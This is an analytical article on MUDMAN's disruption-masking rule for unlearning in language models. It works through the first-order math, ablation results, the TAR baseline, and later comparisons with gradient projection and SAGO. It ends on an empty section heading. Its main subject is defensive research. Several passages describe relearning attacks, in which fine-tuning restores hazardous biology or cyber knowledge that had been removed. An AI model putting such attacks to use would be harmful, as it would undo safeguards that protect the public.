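# Disruption masking in MUDMAN: does updating only sign-agreeing weights make LLM unlearning resist relearning?

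## What is disruption masking, and how does MUDMAN use it?

Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge, skills or tendencies from a model. For large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, the usual targets are facts that would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, private or copyrighted text, and tendencies such as abusiveness. Retraining from scratch without the offending texts would be cleaner, but the initial training on enormous text collections (pre-training) costs too much to repeat for each deletion. Developers therefore edit the finished model.

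Developers work with two sets of text: the forget set, which contains what the model should lose, and the retain set, a sample of text on which it should perform as well as before. On each set, they can compute a loss, a number that is high when the model predicts the text badly. They can also compute a gradient, which lists how fast the loss would grow if each weight (an adjustable number in the model) rose a little. Ordinary training moves each weight a small step against its gradient. Unlearning does the same, but with a loss chosen so that reducing it makes the model worse on the forget set. The simplest choice is the ordinary loss with its sign flipped. But the model uses the same weights for everything else it does. The resulting damage, called disruption, is worse performance or changed predictions on text outside the forget set.

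*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes disruption masking, a rule that limits disruption by letting an unlearning step change a weight only if the unlearning gradient and the retain gradient have the same sign there. MUDMAN (Meta-Unlearning with Disruption Masking And Normalization) combines this rule with two other components. In the paper's ablation, the rule accounted for most of MUDMAN's lead over an earlier method, TAR.

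### Hidden knowledge

Sondej and colleagues ran hundreds of small experiments, and nearly every method they tried produced a high forget loss. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, typically brought the loss back down. Fine-tuning a model to recover knowledge it had unlearned is called a relearning attack, and anyone who can download the weights can carry one out.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test of whether unlearning removes information or only hides it. They made a model unlearn a set of facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Then they fine-tuned the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Training on the other facts could not restore information that had left the weights. Yet for every method they tried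 on knowledge from pre-training, this fine-tuning recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning.

The attacker may not even need dangerous text to undo unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless data that does not overlap with it. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) still describes existing unlearning as shallow, since fine-tuning or a few examples in the prompt can restore the behaviour.

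### TAR and the simulated attacker

One response is to train against the attack itself, as *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) does with a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). TAR borrows from meta-learning, which trains a model to respond to later training in a desired way. It starts from a model that has already been through ordinary unlearning. At each step, it simulates several fine-tuning attacks on copies of the model, each 64 steps long in the experiments on hazardous knowledge, and measures how much of the targeted knowledge the attacked copies have. It then updates the original weights to reduce that amount in future attacks. Differentiating through a whole attack may not be feasible, so TAR uses a first-order approximation, computing the gradient at the attacked copy's weights and applying it to the original model. A second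 loss, on the retain set, pulls the model back towards its former performance.

TAR made hazardous knowledge much harder to recover through fine-tuning, but it also substantially lowered accuracy on unrelated questions. Tamirisa and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the biosecurity part of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, where random guessing scores 25%. After RMU, an older method that scrambles the model's internal activations on hazardous text, the model scored 31.2% before fine-tuning attacks and an average of 64.9% across 26 of them. With TAR, it scored 28.1% before the attacks and 35.2% after. On unrelated questions, the TAR model scored 54.7%, compared with 67.3% for the untouched model. TAR helped less with refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests: attacks after tampering succeeded 63.9% of the time instead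 of 72.5%. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that reuses the original TAR code, also found only a modest reduction in harmfulness for refusal training.

Sondej and colleagues kept the simulated attacker and hypothesized that it helps because naive unlearning makes the circuits behind a skill dormant without erasing them. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, cannot locate a dormant circuit, so unlearning stalls with the relevant weights largely intact. Training a copy of the model, called the adversary, on the forget set reactivates the circuit, so unlearning can continue to erase it using gradients computed on that copy.

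### Why mask at all?

TAR's retain loss repairs damage after it occurs, as most unlearning methods do. The case for masking starts from the difficulty of that repair. The MUDMAN paper argues that pre-training has already used a great deal of computation to bring the weights close to their best values, so retraining on a limited retain set will be slow to undo a careless change. The same team's informal account, *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, adds that such retraining also misses some of the damage. In its example, training a model to stop completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris" also made it forget that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. The unlearning loss does not distinguish forgetting the fact from getting worse at handling the word "capital", since either can make the model worse at the first sentence. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations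 (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) repeats the point that repair is slow, but it too relies on experience rather than a measurement of what repair would take.

The rule itself is short. Write $u_i$ for the unlearning gradient at weight $i$ and $r_i$ for the retain gradient. The masked gradient is

$$g_i = \begin{cases} u_i & \text{if } \operatorname{sign}(u_i) = \operatorname{sign}(r_i) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

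If the unlearning and retain gradients are both positive at a weight, lowering that weight reduces both losses, and if both are negative, raising it does. Where the signs differ, the change that helps unlearning would hurt the retain set, so MUDMAN leaves the weight unchanged. The signs agree at roughly half the weights. Sondej and colleagues first tried ranking weights by how much damage they would do and how much they would contribute to unlearning, with an adjustable cut-off. The best cut-off was around 50%, so they dropped the ranking and used only the signs, which need no tuning. Gradient projection, a milder, related method, treats all weights as one vector and removes only the component of the update that opposes the retain gradient.

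In *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients*, Dine, Furon and Faure (2025) derived the same mask differently, while working on image classifiers. They treated unlearning as the constrained optimisation problem of minimising the unlearning loss without letting the retain loss exceed its starting value. At a solution, there should be no weight that could be changed to improve both losses, which suggests updating exactly the weights that still can be. They also note that earlier work on combining gradients from several sources had used a similar "AND" mask.

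### One pass through the loop

TAR runs its simulated attacks in a loop nested inside each training step, and trains several adversaries briefly. MUDMAN uses a single loop and trains one adversary for longer. Each pass through this loop goes as follows.

1. **Retain step.** The algorithm computes the retain gradient $r$ of the main model on a fresh batch and folds it into a running average, the retain accumulator: $a \leftarrow \mu a + (1-\mu) r$, where $\mu$ sets how slowly old batches fade. It then moves the main model a small step against $a$.
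2. **Adversary step.** The adversary takes one ordinary training step on a batch from the forget set, which makes it better at the unwanted skill. Every so many loops, the algorithm discards the adversary and makes a fresh copy of the main model.
3. **Unlearning gradient.** On the same forget batch, the algorithm computes the gradient of the unlearning loss with respect to the adversary's weights.
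4. **Normalisation.** It divides this gradient by its overall length across all the trained modules. Without this the gradients shrink late in a run and unlearning slows down.
5. **Mask.** It sets the gradient to zero at every weight where its sign differs from that of the accumulator.
6. **Update of the main model.** What is left, multiplied by the unlearning rate, comes off the main model's weights.

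MUDMAN still retrains on the retain set in step 1 and adds the mask on top. The accumulator lets the mask draw on more than one batch of text. A similar running average for the unlearning gradient brought no benefit, and the authors infer that a method needs accurate knowledge of which weight changes would harm performance on the retain set, but only a rough idea of which weights matter for forgetting.

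With the sign-flipped ordinary loss, the unlearning gradient in step 3 is the adversary's training gradient reversed, so the main model moves away from whatever the adversary is currently learning. The WMDP experiments used a different loss, which pushes the model towards maximum uncertainty about the next word. The mask works the same way with either loss.

MUDMAN leaves most of the main model unchanged. The language models it works on alternate attention layers, which carry information between positions in a text, with MLPs, small networks that process each position separately. An MLP's first layer determines which of its neurons switch on, and a later layer turns their activity into output. Llama and many other recent models use gated MLPs, in which weights called the gate projection feed the activation function and so control how far each neuron switches on. MUDMAN trains only the gate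 projections, or the first MLP layers in models without gates. Sondej and colleagues compared modules and found that training the later MLP layers and the query and key matrices in attention harmed retain performance a lot and contributed little to unlearning. Restricting training also saves memory, since only the trained modules need an accumulator and a second set of weights for the adversary.

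The paper suggests that the first layers succeed probably because only their weights can switch an MLP neuron off. A neuron that is off passes no gradient to its incoming or outgoing weights, so fine-tuning cannot revive it. This is somewhat at odds with the account of dormant circuits, which are supposed to come back quickly under fine-tuning. Perhaps the difference is how thoroughly the neurons are switched off.

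### The first-order argument

The reason to expect a masked step to spare the retain set is a line of calculus. Let $R$ be the retain loss of the main model and $r$ its exact gradient. A step of size $\eta$ along the masked gradient changes each weight by $-\eta g_i$, and for small $\eta$ the retain loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta R \approx -\eta \sum_i g_i r_i = -\eta \sum_{i\,\text{kept}} u_i r_i .$$

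At every weight the mask keeps, $u_i$ and $r_i$ have the same sign, so their product cannot be negative. The sum of these products is therefore at least zero, so the retain loss cannot rise to this order of approximation.

A model with four weights makes the trade visible. Both gradients in the table have length 1.

| Weight | Unlearning gradient | Retain gradient | Product | Gradient after the mask |
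|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.35 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.05 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.7 | −0.35 | 0 |

Without the mask, the products add up to −0.60, so the retain loss rises by 0.60η while the unlearning loss falls by 1.00η. The mask keeps only the second and third weights. The retain loss then falls by 0.10η, but the unlearning loss falls by only 0.26η (0.1² + 0.5²). The masked step would have to be nearly four times as large to achieve the original amount of unlearning.

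The example takes both gradients on one model, whereas MUDMAN takes the unlearning gradient on the adversary. This doesn't change the result for the retain loss, because the argument holds for any vector $u$ as long as the mask compares it with the main model's true retain gradient. The figure for unlearning is less reliable, because it depends on how well the main model's unlearning gradient agrees with the adversary's at the surviving weights. The mask doesn't guarantee that the main model's unlearning loss falls at all.

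The claim in the MUDMAN paper's abstract that masking "ensures all updates are non-disruptive" is stronger than the calculus supports. One reason is that real steps have a finite size, and the approximation leaves out a term that grows with the square of η and depends on the curvature of the retain loss. If this curvature has the same positive value $h$ in every direction in the four-weight model, the omitted term is $0.13h\eta^2$, and the retain loss rises despite the masking once η exceeds about $0.77/h$. Dine and colleagues therefore limit their version of the guarantee to a sufficiently small learning rate.

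The largest safe step depends on the retain gradient. MUDMAN's premise that pre-trained weights are near-optimal therefore weakens the case for masking, because it implies that retain gradients are close to zero. If the retain gradient in the example were ten times smaller, the largest safe step would be ten times smaller too, but normalisation would keep the unlearning gradient at the same length before the mask. At a perfect optimum there would be no first-order benefit, and any movement along a curved direction would do damage.

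The other weak point is the accumulator, which only estimates the true retain gradient. It averages gradients from a limited number of batches, and the older ones were computed at weights that have since changed. If it had the wrong sign at the first weight in the table, the mask would let that weight's update through, adding 0.35η to the retain loss and turning the 0.10η fall into a rise of 0.25η. A wrong sign at the third weight would do no damage but would block almost all the unlearning. Noise most easily flips the signs of small components, which may be common. When Dine and colleagues estimated the reliability of signs from single batches in an image classifier, about a quarter of the weights probably agreed, a quarter probably disagreed, and the remaining half had a close to even chance of agreeing. In one of their setups, adding the plain mask to an unlearning method cut test accuracy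 from 94.8% to 76.0%, which they attributed to such noise. They took signs from individual batches, without MUDMAN's running average, so their result shows how badly the rule can fail but not how often MUDMAN does.

Averaging more batches would not solve the problem either, because the retain set covers only a sample of what the model can do. A step that lowers the loss on encyclopedia articles may still harm the model's arithmetic. Sondej and Yang concede that the retain updates used for filtering never match the actual disruption perfectly, and that some disruption gets through.

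## What did the original ablation measure, and what did it find?

Because of noise and finite step sizes, the sign rule doesn't prevent all damage, so only experiments can show how much it helps. Sondej and colleagues ran an ablation, which removes one component of a method to measure what it contributes. They compared TAR with the full MUDMAN method and three versions of it, one without the mask, one without meta-learning (the adversary) and one without normalisation. Each time, they unlearned, ran a fixed relearning attack and measured how badly the model still did on the forget set.

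### Models, tasks and limits

The team used three small models. Trials on Pythia-14m, which has 14 million weights, took about 18 seconds on average, so the team could test ideas quickly. They used SmolLM-135M (135 million weights) and Llama-3.2-1B (roughly a billion) to check the results on larger and newer models.

The team used two forget sets. The first was Python functions, with Wikipedia text as the retain set. The team stripped the comments from the code so that the models would not unlearn English along with Python. Forgetting Python is not a practical goal, but loss on code gives a clear signal for comparing methods. The second forget set was Pile-Bio, the molecular biology texts in a large pre-training collection called the Pile, with the rest of the Pile as the retain set. The score for both was the forget loss after relearning, so higher was better. For Llama, the team also measured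 accuracy on WMDP-Bio, the 1,273 biosecurity questions in WMDP. The two smaller models did little better than guessing on these questions even before unlearning.

Results in this field depend heavily on learning rates and other settings, so the team ran an automated search for each method on each task with Optuna, which uses the scores of earlier trials to choose settings for later ones. Each trial was one run of unlearning followed by one run of relearning.

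| Experiment | Trials per search | Unlearning passes | Relearning passes | Hours per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-14m | 800 | 300 | 300 | 4 |
| SmolLM-135M | 500 | 300 | 300 | 9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 500 | 120 | 120 | 7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WMDP-Bio | 300 | 480 | 240 | 20 |

The table counts forward and backward passes through the model, which keeps computation roughly equal between methods. A MUDMAN loop takes five passes and an ordinary fine-tuning update takes two. By that count, unlearning on Llama ran for about 24 loops in the main experiments, and the attacker had about 60 updates to reverse it.

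Each experiment used one fixed attack, plain gradient descent on the forget set, with a learning rate of 0.001 (0.0003 for WMDP-Bio). The team also tried attacks with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, but the results were too erratic to compare methods. They suspected that some LoRAs had a lucky starting point. It was sensible to leave LoRA out of the ablation for that reason, but a real attacker could try several starting points and keep the best.

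Each experiment also had a disruption budget, the most damage a trial could do before the team rejected it. In the forget-loss experiments, a trial failed if the retain loss rose more than 0.05 above its initial value, which means the model gives the correct next token about 5% less probability (as a geometric average). For WMDP-Bio, the limit in the paper's main text is instead a drop of one percentage point on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. According to an appendix, the same experiment also had retain-loss limits. Unlearning paused at a rise of 0.05 until retraining had repaired the damage, and the trial failed at a rise of 0.1.

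### What happened without the mask

MUDMAN beat TAR on all three models and both forget sets. Sondej and colleagues report that switching off the mask made "a huge difference" to the forget loss, and they credit the mask with most of MUDMAN's lead over TAR. They mention no exceptions for particular models or tasks.

The gain on biology may still have been modest in absolute terms. A commenter on the team's forum post estimated that Pile-Bio loss rose by about 0.3, which would cut the average probability of the correct next token by about a quarter. That estimate is rough and covers only one model, and the rises in Python loss may have been quite different.

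On WMDP-Bio, a Llama model with no unlearning scored 45.5% after the same relearning, and random guessing would score 25%. MUDMAN lowered accuracy, and the mask again accounted for most of its lead over TAR. But the drop was small, and Filip Sondej, the paper's first author, later called it "underwhelming".

The mask's advantage was also smaller when the team tried to remove a tendency, in this case cruelty. The forget set was questions and answers about animal abuse, and the retain set was benign answers from the same collection. Masking brought "some benefit", but the choice of unlearning loss mattered more. Flipping the sign of the ordinary loss worked much better than using an alternative that lowers only the unwanted token's score.

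### The other two components

The clearest figures in the paper concern normalisation. In a separate test on pythia-14m and Python, the forget loss after relearning was 4.80 without normalisation and 8.51 with the version MUDMAN uses. These losses correspond to giving the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 120 and 1 in 5,000, respectively. Two other ways of normalising reached 7.6, and the team doesn't treat the differences between the three as meaningful. This test ran for 600 unlearning passes, twice as many as the main ablation on the same model. Gradients shrink late in unlearning, so normalisation should help most in long runs.

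In the main ablation, normalisation and meta-learning each helped in some settings but not in others. Removing one of them occasionally improved the score slightly, but never significantly. Both clearly improved results on WMDP-Bio. Sondej and colleagues conclude that each of the three components "significantly improves" robustness across datasets and models, which is too strong for normalisation and meta-learning.

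Meta-learning did not improve the unlearning of cruelty. The team found this puzzling and suggested that cruel tendencies may be "shallower" than skills and knowledge. If the adversary works by reactivating dormant circuits, it should help less when there are few to reactivate. Another experiment fits this explanation. The team dropped the adversary, computed the unlearning gradient on the forget set once, before unlearning began, and kept applying it through the mask. This worked about as well as full meta-learning at first, but fell behind once the model had changed too much for the old gradient to be useful.

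The forget-loss ablation used the published MUDMAN algorithm with one addition, which the team calls adversary decay. At each step, it moved the adversary's weights slightly towards those of the main model. The team later dropped it, and their explanations don't quite match. In one appendix, they describe adversary decay as among their most promising ideas and say that removing it dramatically hurt unlearning on Python, but that they dropped it because it was unreliable on other datasets. In another, they say that it doesn't help and only complicates the algorithm. The comparison with and without the mask is probably still fair, since both versions could use adversary decay, but the Python scores may not carry over to the published algorithm.

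### Masks that the team rejected

Before settling on the sign rule, the team tried other ways of choosing which weights to change, mostly on pythia-14m and Python. Adding up retain gradients from many texts can make a change that hurts in one context and helps in another look neutral. To be more cautious, the team added up absolute values instead, so that a weight with strong effects in either direction counted as dangerous. This protected those weights but also treated helpful changes as harmful. Shrinking the helpful effects without reversing them worked much better, but still not as well as the sign rule.

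Gradient projection was another candidate. Researchers in continual learning, who study how to train a model on new tasks without harming its performance on old ones, use a version called A-GEM. In their forum post *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, Sondej, Yang and Windys (2025) report that it helped but that masking worked better. They give no figures.

The first-order calculation would suggest a different outcome. In the four-weight example from the previous section, projection would leave the retain loss unchanged and lower the unlearning loss by 0.64η, compared with 0.26η for masking. If masking still works better in practice, errors in the estimated retain gradient may be the reason. Because projection is expected to leave the retain loss unchanged, a small error can make the step raise it. Masking is expected to lower the retain loss slightly, which can offset some of the error.

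In the percentile test, the best share of weights to update was also about half. This is evidence against the idea that unlearning should change only a tiny set of weights, at least in this setting. But it does not show how much of the benefit comes from the signs and how much from changing fewer weights. Updating a random half of the weights would separate the two effects, but the team lists no such control. There is some reason to expect a random mask to fail, because on average it would halve both the first-order damage and the unlearning, and a higher learning rate would then restore both.

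Sondej and colleagues tested most of these alternatives in isolation, many without meta-learning, and warn that they may have missed useful combinations. Their ranking of masks is therefore less reliable than the results of the main ablation, which covered three models and two forget sets.

### The TAR baseline and the 40% figure

The ablation uses a reduced version of the published TAR method. To get a clean comparison, the team rewrote TAR to use a single training loop and removed its first stage, which scrambles the model's representations of the forget set before meta-learning begins. These changes make the effect of the mask easier to isolate, but they also mean that MUDMAN's lead is over the core of TAR, not the full method.

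The full TAR method would hardly have fitted into the experiment. One of its simulated attacks lasts 64 steps, or 128 passes, which is more than the whole unlearning stage for Llama in the forget-loss experiments. The TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues published also lost 12.6 percentage points on unrelated questions, while the WMDP-Bio experiment allowed a loss of one point on MMLU. The ablation can show which method does better under tight limits on compute and accuracy loss, but not which would do better if a developer loosened those limits enough to use full TAR.

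According to the abstract, MUDMAN outperforms TAR "by 40%", but Sondej and colleagues don't say what this is a percentage of. It could be the forget loss, the rise in forget loss over the baseline, the fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy, or an average over several settings. It can hardly mean 40 percentage points of WMDP-Bio accuracy, because the baseline is only 20.5 points above guessing. The abstract in the NeurIPS 2025 conference listing repeats the figure without explaining it. Without knowing what the 40% measures, readers can't use it to compare MUDMAN with any other method.

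### What the error bars cover

Each bar in the ablation is the average of the last 30 valid trials in one search, or the last 60 for WMDP-Bio, and each error bar is the standard error of those trials. A standard error shows how precisely a sample estimates an average if the observations are independent. Late trials in an adaptive search are not, because Optuna chose their settings from the results of the same earlier trials. The error bars also don't capture the uncertainty from where the search started, since a different start might have led to other settings with a different average.

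The normalisation test's score of 8.51 has a standard error of 0.55 over 50 trials, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.9 between single trials. Results therefore varied a great deal even late in the search.

Averaging late trials also favors methods that are easy to tune. A method that does very well in only a narrow range of settings could get a lower bar than one that does fairly well almost everywhere. This is reasonable, since developers have to tune their methods too, but it differs from comparing each method at its best.

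Repeating every search with new random seeds would have taken about as long as the original ablation, roughly 300 hours on a single graphics processor. Without repeats, the best evidence that the mask's benefit did not come from a lucky search is that it appeared across different models and tasks, since a large effect is unlikely to recur by chance. The smaller differences, such as those from removing meta-learning in a single setting, lack this evidence.

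### More forgetting or more durable forgetting?

Even if the mask's effect is real, the ablation doesn't show what kind of effect it is. Suppose that unlearning raises the forget loss by an amount $D$, and that a share $s$ of this rise survives the attack. The final score is then roughly

$$L_{\text{after}} \approx L_{\text{baseline}} + sD.$$

The score depends only on the product $sD$. A method that raises the loss by 4 and keeps a quarter of the rise scores the same as one that raises it by 2 and keeps half, even though the first causes more forgetting and the second causes more durable forgetting.

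The disruption budget makes this ambiguity hard to avoid. A method that does less damage per step can take more or larger steps before it reaches the limit, so it can achieve a larger $D$. The mask could therefore produce better results even if it left $s$ unchanged. The fixed amount of computation also favors the mask, because without it a method may have to unlearn slowly to stay within the budget, and then run out of passes.

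The team's exploratory experiments, in which relearning undid nearly every method, suggest that $s$ generally differs a lot between methods. But they don't show how much the masked and unmasked versions in the ablation had forgotten when the attack began. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by stopping both versions at the same forget loss before attacking them, or by plotting the forget loss throughout the attack.

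A commenter on *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* brought up the missing plots. This was evidently Fabien Roger, since Sondej refers in his reply to "your paper with Aghyad Deeb". Roger welcomed the focus on performance after relearning, but wanted a few relearning curves to see how much of the result came from stopping the attack too early. Sondej agreed and promised curves in the next paper, along with a test like Deeb and Roger's in which relearning runs until it converges.

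Roger also objected to a chart illustrating the mask's effect, in which ordinary unlearning sharply raises the retain loss and masked unlearning does not. He suspected that better settings would have avoided most of that damage. Sondej replied that the chart was separate from the main experiments. He said a lower unlearning rate would have let retraining keep up better, though not perfectly, and would have made training much longer. He suggested it might be fairer to claim that masking achieves the same unlearning, within the same disruption budget, with less computation. This efficiency claim could be true even if masked unlearning were no harder to reverse.

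He was also unsure which quantity a comparison should hold constant: computation, disruption or the amount of unlearning. When developing new techniques, he preferred to skip retraining, unlearn up to a small disruption threshold, and see which technique produced the most unlearning. This measures $D$ for a given amount of disruption and leaves $s$ for a separate test.

Roger thought the WMDP-Bio results were surprisingly weak for a model whose Pile-Bio loss had risen by 0.3. He thought they fit a wider pattern of meta-learning methods doing poorly against attacks they were not trained against. The ablation's design partly supports this worry, because the searches tuned every method against the same attack that produced its final score. Sondej had the impression that meta-learning generalised fairly well, but he had not checked this rigorously. He attributed the small drop in accuracy to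 the technique still not being selective enough and to the small overlap between Pile-Bio and the WMDP questions.

The poor overlap affects the attack as well as the unlearning. The attack retrained the model on Pile-Bio, so if those texts contain little of what WMDP-Bio tests, they are a poor source for recovering it. An attacker with better-chosen texts might recover more. Sondej's reply mentioned newer experiments with a more targeted forget set, where WMDP accuracy fell from 40% to 28% with very little rise in retain loss. Those experiments used a different technique, which removes irrelevant representations from the model's activations before computing the gradients, so their success can't be credited to the sign rule.

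## Does the sign rule reduce collateral damage in later experiments?

The original ablation doesn't show how much disruption the mask prevents, because every version had the same disruption budget. Later experiments test this more directly by measuring what other knowledge a model retains after unlearning. The main alternative to masking is gradient projection, which treats all the weights together.

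### Projection on the same four weights

Projection came to unlearning from other fields. In continual learning, GEM (2017) and its cheaper successor A-GEM corrected each update so that, to first order, it would not raise the loss on earlier tasks. PCGrad (2020) did something similar for conflicting tasks trained together. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GRU*, applied the idea to unlearning in language models. Their method looks for the vector closest to the unlearning gradient $u$ that does not oppose the retain gradient $r$. The solution is

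$$\tilde{u} = u + \frac{\max(-\langle u, r\rangle,\, 0)}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\, r,$$

where $\langle u, r\rangle$ is the sum of the products $u_i r_i$ over all weights. If this sum is zero or positive, the unlearning gradient stays as it is. If it is negative, the method adds just enough of the retain gradient to bring it to zero.

In the four-weight example, the sum is −0.60 and the retain gradient has length 1, so projection adds 0.60 times the retain gradient.

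| Rule | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Retain loss | Unlearning loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.60η | −1.00η |
| Projection | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.56 | −0.08 | 0 | −0.64η |
| Mask | 0 | −0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.10η | −0.26η |

Projection keeps much more of the unlearning, but it leaves the retain loss unchanged only because harmful and helpful weight changes cancel out. The first and fourth weights still move in the harmful direction. To offset them, the second moves four times as far as it would have without projection. These changes cancel on average over the retain set, but the model would get worse on a text that depends mainly on the first weight.

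To match the projected step's unlearning, the masked step must be about 2.5 times as large, which would lower the retain loss by 0.25η to first order. But larger steps also do more damage through curvature. With the same curvature $h$ in every direction, that damage is $0.79h\eta^2$ for the mask and $0.32h\eta^2$ for projection, so masking is better only while η is below about $0.53/h$. This threshold shrinks as the retain gradient shrinks, so these calculations alone don't give a reason to prefer masking, especially if pre-trained weights are close to their best values, where that gradient is small.

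Both rules fail when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, because neither produces an update. *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery* (2025) addresses this by adding a tolerance, so that projection starts only when the conflict is large enough.

The MUDMAN team preferred masking because A-GEM "does not go far enough", as they write in *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*. Neither the post nor the text of the MUDMAN paper gives a figure for projection.

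### A sign gate from another group

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, supply the missing numbers, though for a different method. Their SAGO (Sign-Align Gradient Optimization) uses the same test as disruption masking at each weight, but does something else when the signs conflict:

$$s_i = \begin{cases} \gamma\, u_i & \text{if } u_i r_i \ge 0 \\ \alpha\, r_i & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

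where $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ set the strength of unlearning and retention. MUDMAN applies its retain update to every weight it trains, in a separate step. SAGO applies the retain gradient only where the signs conflict. It also has no adversary and takes its signs from single batches, without a running average.

With both strengths set to 1, SAGO's step in the four-weight example is (−0.5, −0.1, 0.5, 0.7). This step lowers the retain loss by 0.84η but raises the unlearning loss by 0.44η, so the model would relearn what it was supposed to forget. Real gradients conflict less, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. The retain and unlearning gradients have a similarity of −0.60 in the example, but Xiao and colleagues measured an average of −0.35 under SAGO over 100 training steps on the cybersecurity part of WMDP.

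SAGO's combined update had an average similarity of 0.57 with the retain gradient and 0.17 with the unlearning gradient. The figures were 0.52 and 0.29 for projection, and 0.42 and 0.50 for simply adding the two gradients. SAGO therefore favours retention over unlearning more than the other two methods do, so a fair comparison has to hold the amount of forgetting constant.

Xiao and colleagues also claim that SAGO always aligns more closely with the retain gradient than projection does. The measured averages support this as a description of what usually happens, but it isn't true for every pair of gradients. If the unlearning gradient is (1, 0.1) and the retain gradient is (0.1, 1), the signs agree at both weights, so SAGO drops the retain gradient, and the cosine similarity between its update and the retain gradient is only 0.20. Projection finds no conflict, so it adds the two gradients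 and reaches 0.77.

### What SAGO preserved

The team ran two sets of experiments. For WMDP, they used Zephyr-7B, with Wikipedia text as the retain set, and used MMLU to measure what the model kept. For RWKU, a benchmark of knowledge about famous people, they made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 50 people at once, with Wikipedia passages about 50 others as the retain set. RWKU scores measure how much of the reference answers the model's answers reproduce, and a separate set of questions covers "neighbours", subjects close to the forgotten people.

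Xiao and colleagues used three unlearning losses: the ordinary loss with its sign flipped, NPO, and SimNPO. The last two are bounded, so they change the model less once it has become bad at predicting the text. They combined each loss with the retain loss in three ways, and tuned the settings to match forgetting as closely as possible before comparing retention. In the table, lower scores are better for forgetting, and higher scores are better for MMLU and neighbours.

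| Loss and rule | Bio forget | Bio MMLU | Cyber forget | Cyber MMLU | RWKU forget | RWKU neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4 | 59.8 | 44.4 | 59.8 | 83.2 | 85.1 |
| Sign-flipped, plain sum | 24.7 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 55.6 | 10.7 | 15.5 |
| Sign-flipped, projection | 24.5 | 53.0 | 27.0 | 58.5 | 2.3 | 18.8 |
| Sign-flipped, SAGO | 26.0 | 54.1 | 26.2 | 59.7 | 3.9 | 32.1 |
| NPO, plain sum | 30.5 | 38.2 | 31.8 | 46.8 | 8.9 | 13.1 |
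| NPO, projection | 32.9 | 55.4 | 30.8 | 57.5 | 3.0 | 28.4 |
| NPO, SAGO | 30.0 | 56.0 | 29.6 | 58.5 | 5.4 | 41.7 |
| SimNPO, plain sum | 26.1 | 26.7 | 31.4 | 51.4 | 9.0 | 44.9 |
| SimNPO, projection | 28.7 | 56.4 | 31.1 | 57.9 | 13.3 | 53.5 |
| SimNPO, SAGO | 28.2 | 57.4 | 29.1 | 58.3 | 12.9 | 56.9 |

With SimNPO on the biology questions, SAGO raised MMLU from 26.7 to 57.4, while projection raised it to 56.4. Almost all of the gain came from dealing with the conflict between the gradients at all, and only one point came from doing so weight by weight. SAGO beat projection in all six WMDP comparisons, but only by 0.4 to 1.2 points.

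Plain summation is a weak baseline because it leaves the model at 26.7% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. A model that has lost nearly everything MMLU measures would fail the WMDP questions whether or not it had specifically forgotten any biology. Fabien Roger's objection to the MUDMAN chart, that better settings might have avoided most of the damage, applies to this baseline too. Projection is a more useful comparison, but it is still hard to compare the methods at equal levels of forgetting, because WMDP accuracy stops falling near 25% however much further unlearning goes.

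SAGO's lead over projection was larger on RWKU, at 13.3 points of neighbour retention for both the sign-flipped loss and NPO, and 3.4 for SimNPO. With the first two losses, SAGO also forgot slightly less, by 1.6 and 2.4 points, which may account for some of the difference. With SimNPO, it did slightly better on both forgetting and retention. Neighbouring subjects probably share more with the forget set than general academic questions do, which would leave more damage for SAGO to prevent. It didn't always prevent most of this damage, and its best neighbour score was 56.9, about two thirds of the original model's.

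SAGO differs from projection in its sign test, but it also drops the retain gradient wherever the signs agree. The gap between the two methods therefore doesn't quite isolate the effect of the sign test, although Xiao and colleagues argue that it does. Testing SAGO's mask with the full retain gradient, as in MUDMAN, would separate the two changes. Another comparison suggests that finer control helps. With the sign-flipped loss on biology, MMLU was 51.0 when projection treated the whole model as one vector, 53.0 when it treated each module separately and 54.1 with SAGO. On cybersecurity, the scores were 58.1, 58.5 and 59.7.

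These results are the best independent evidence that a sign rule can reduce collateral damage in language models. They don't show whether the unlearning lasts, because Xiao and colleagues tested no relearning attack. The researchers also cite MUDMAN but don't compare SAGO with it.

### When the mask removes the retain gradient too

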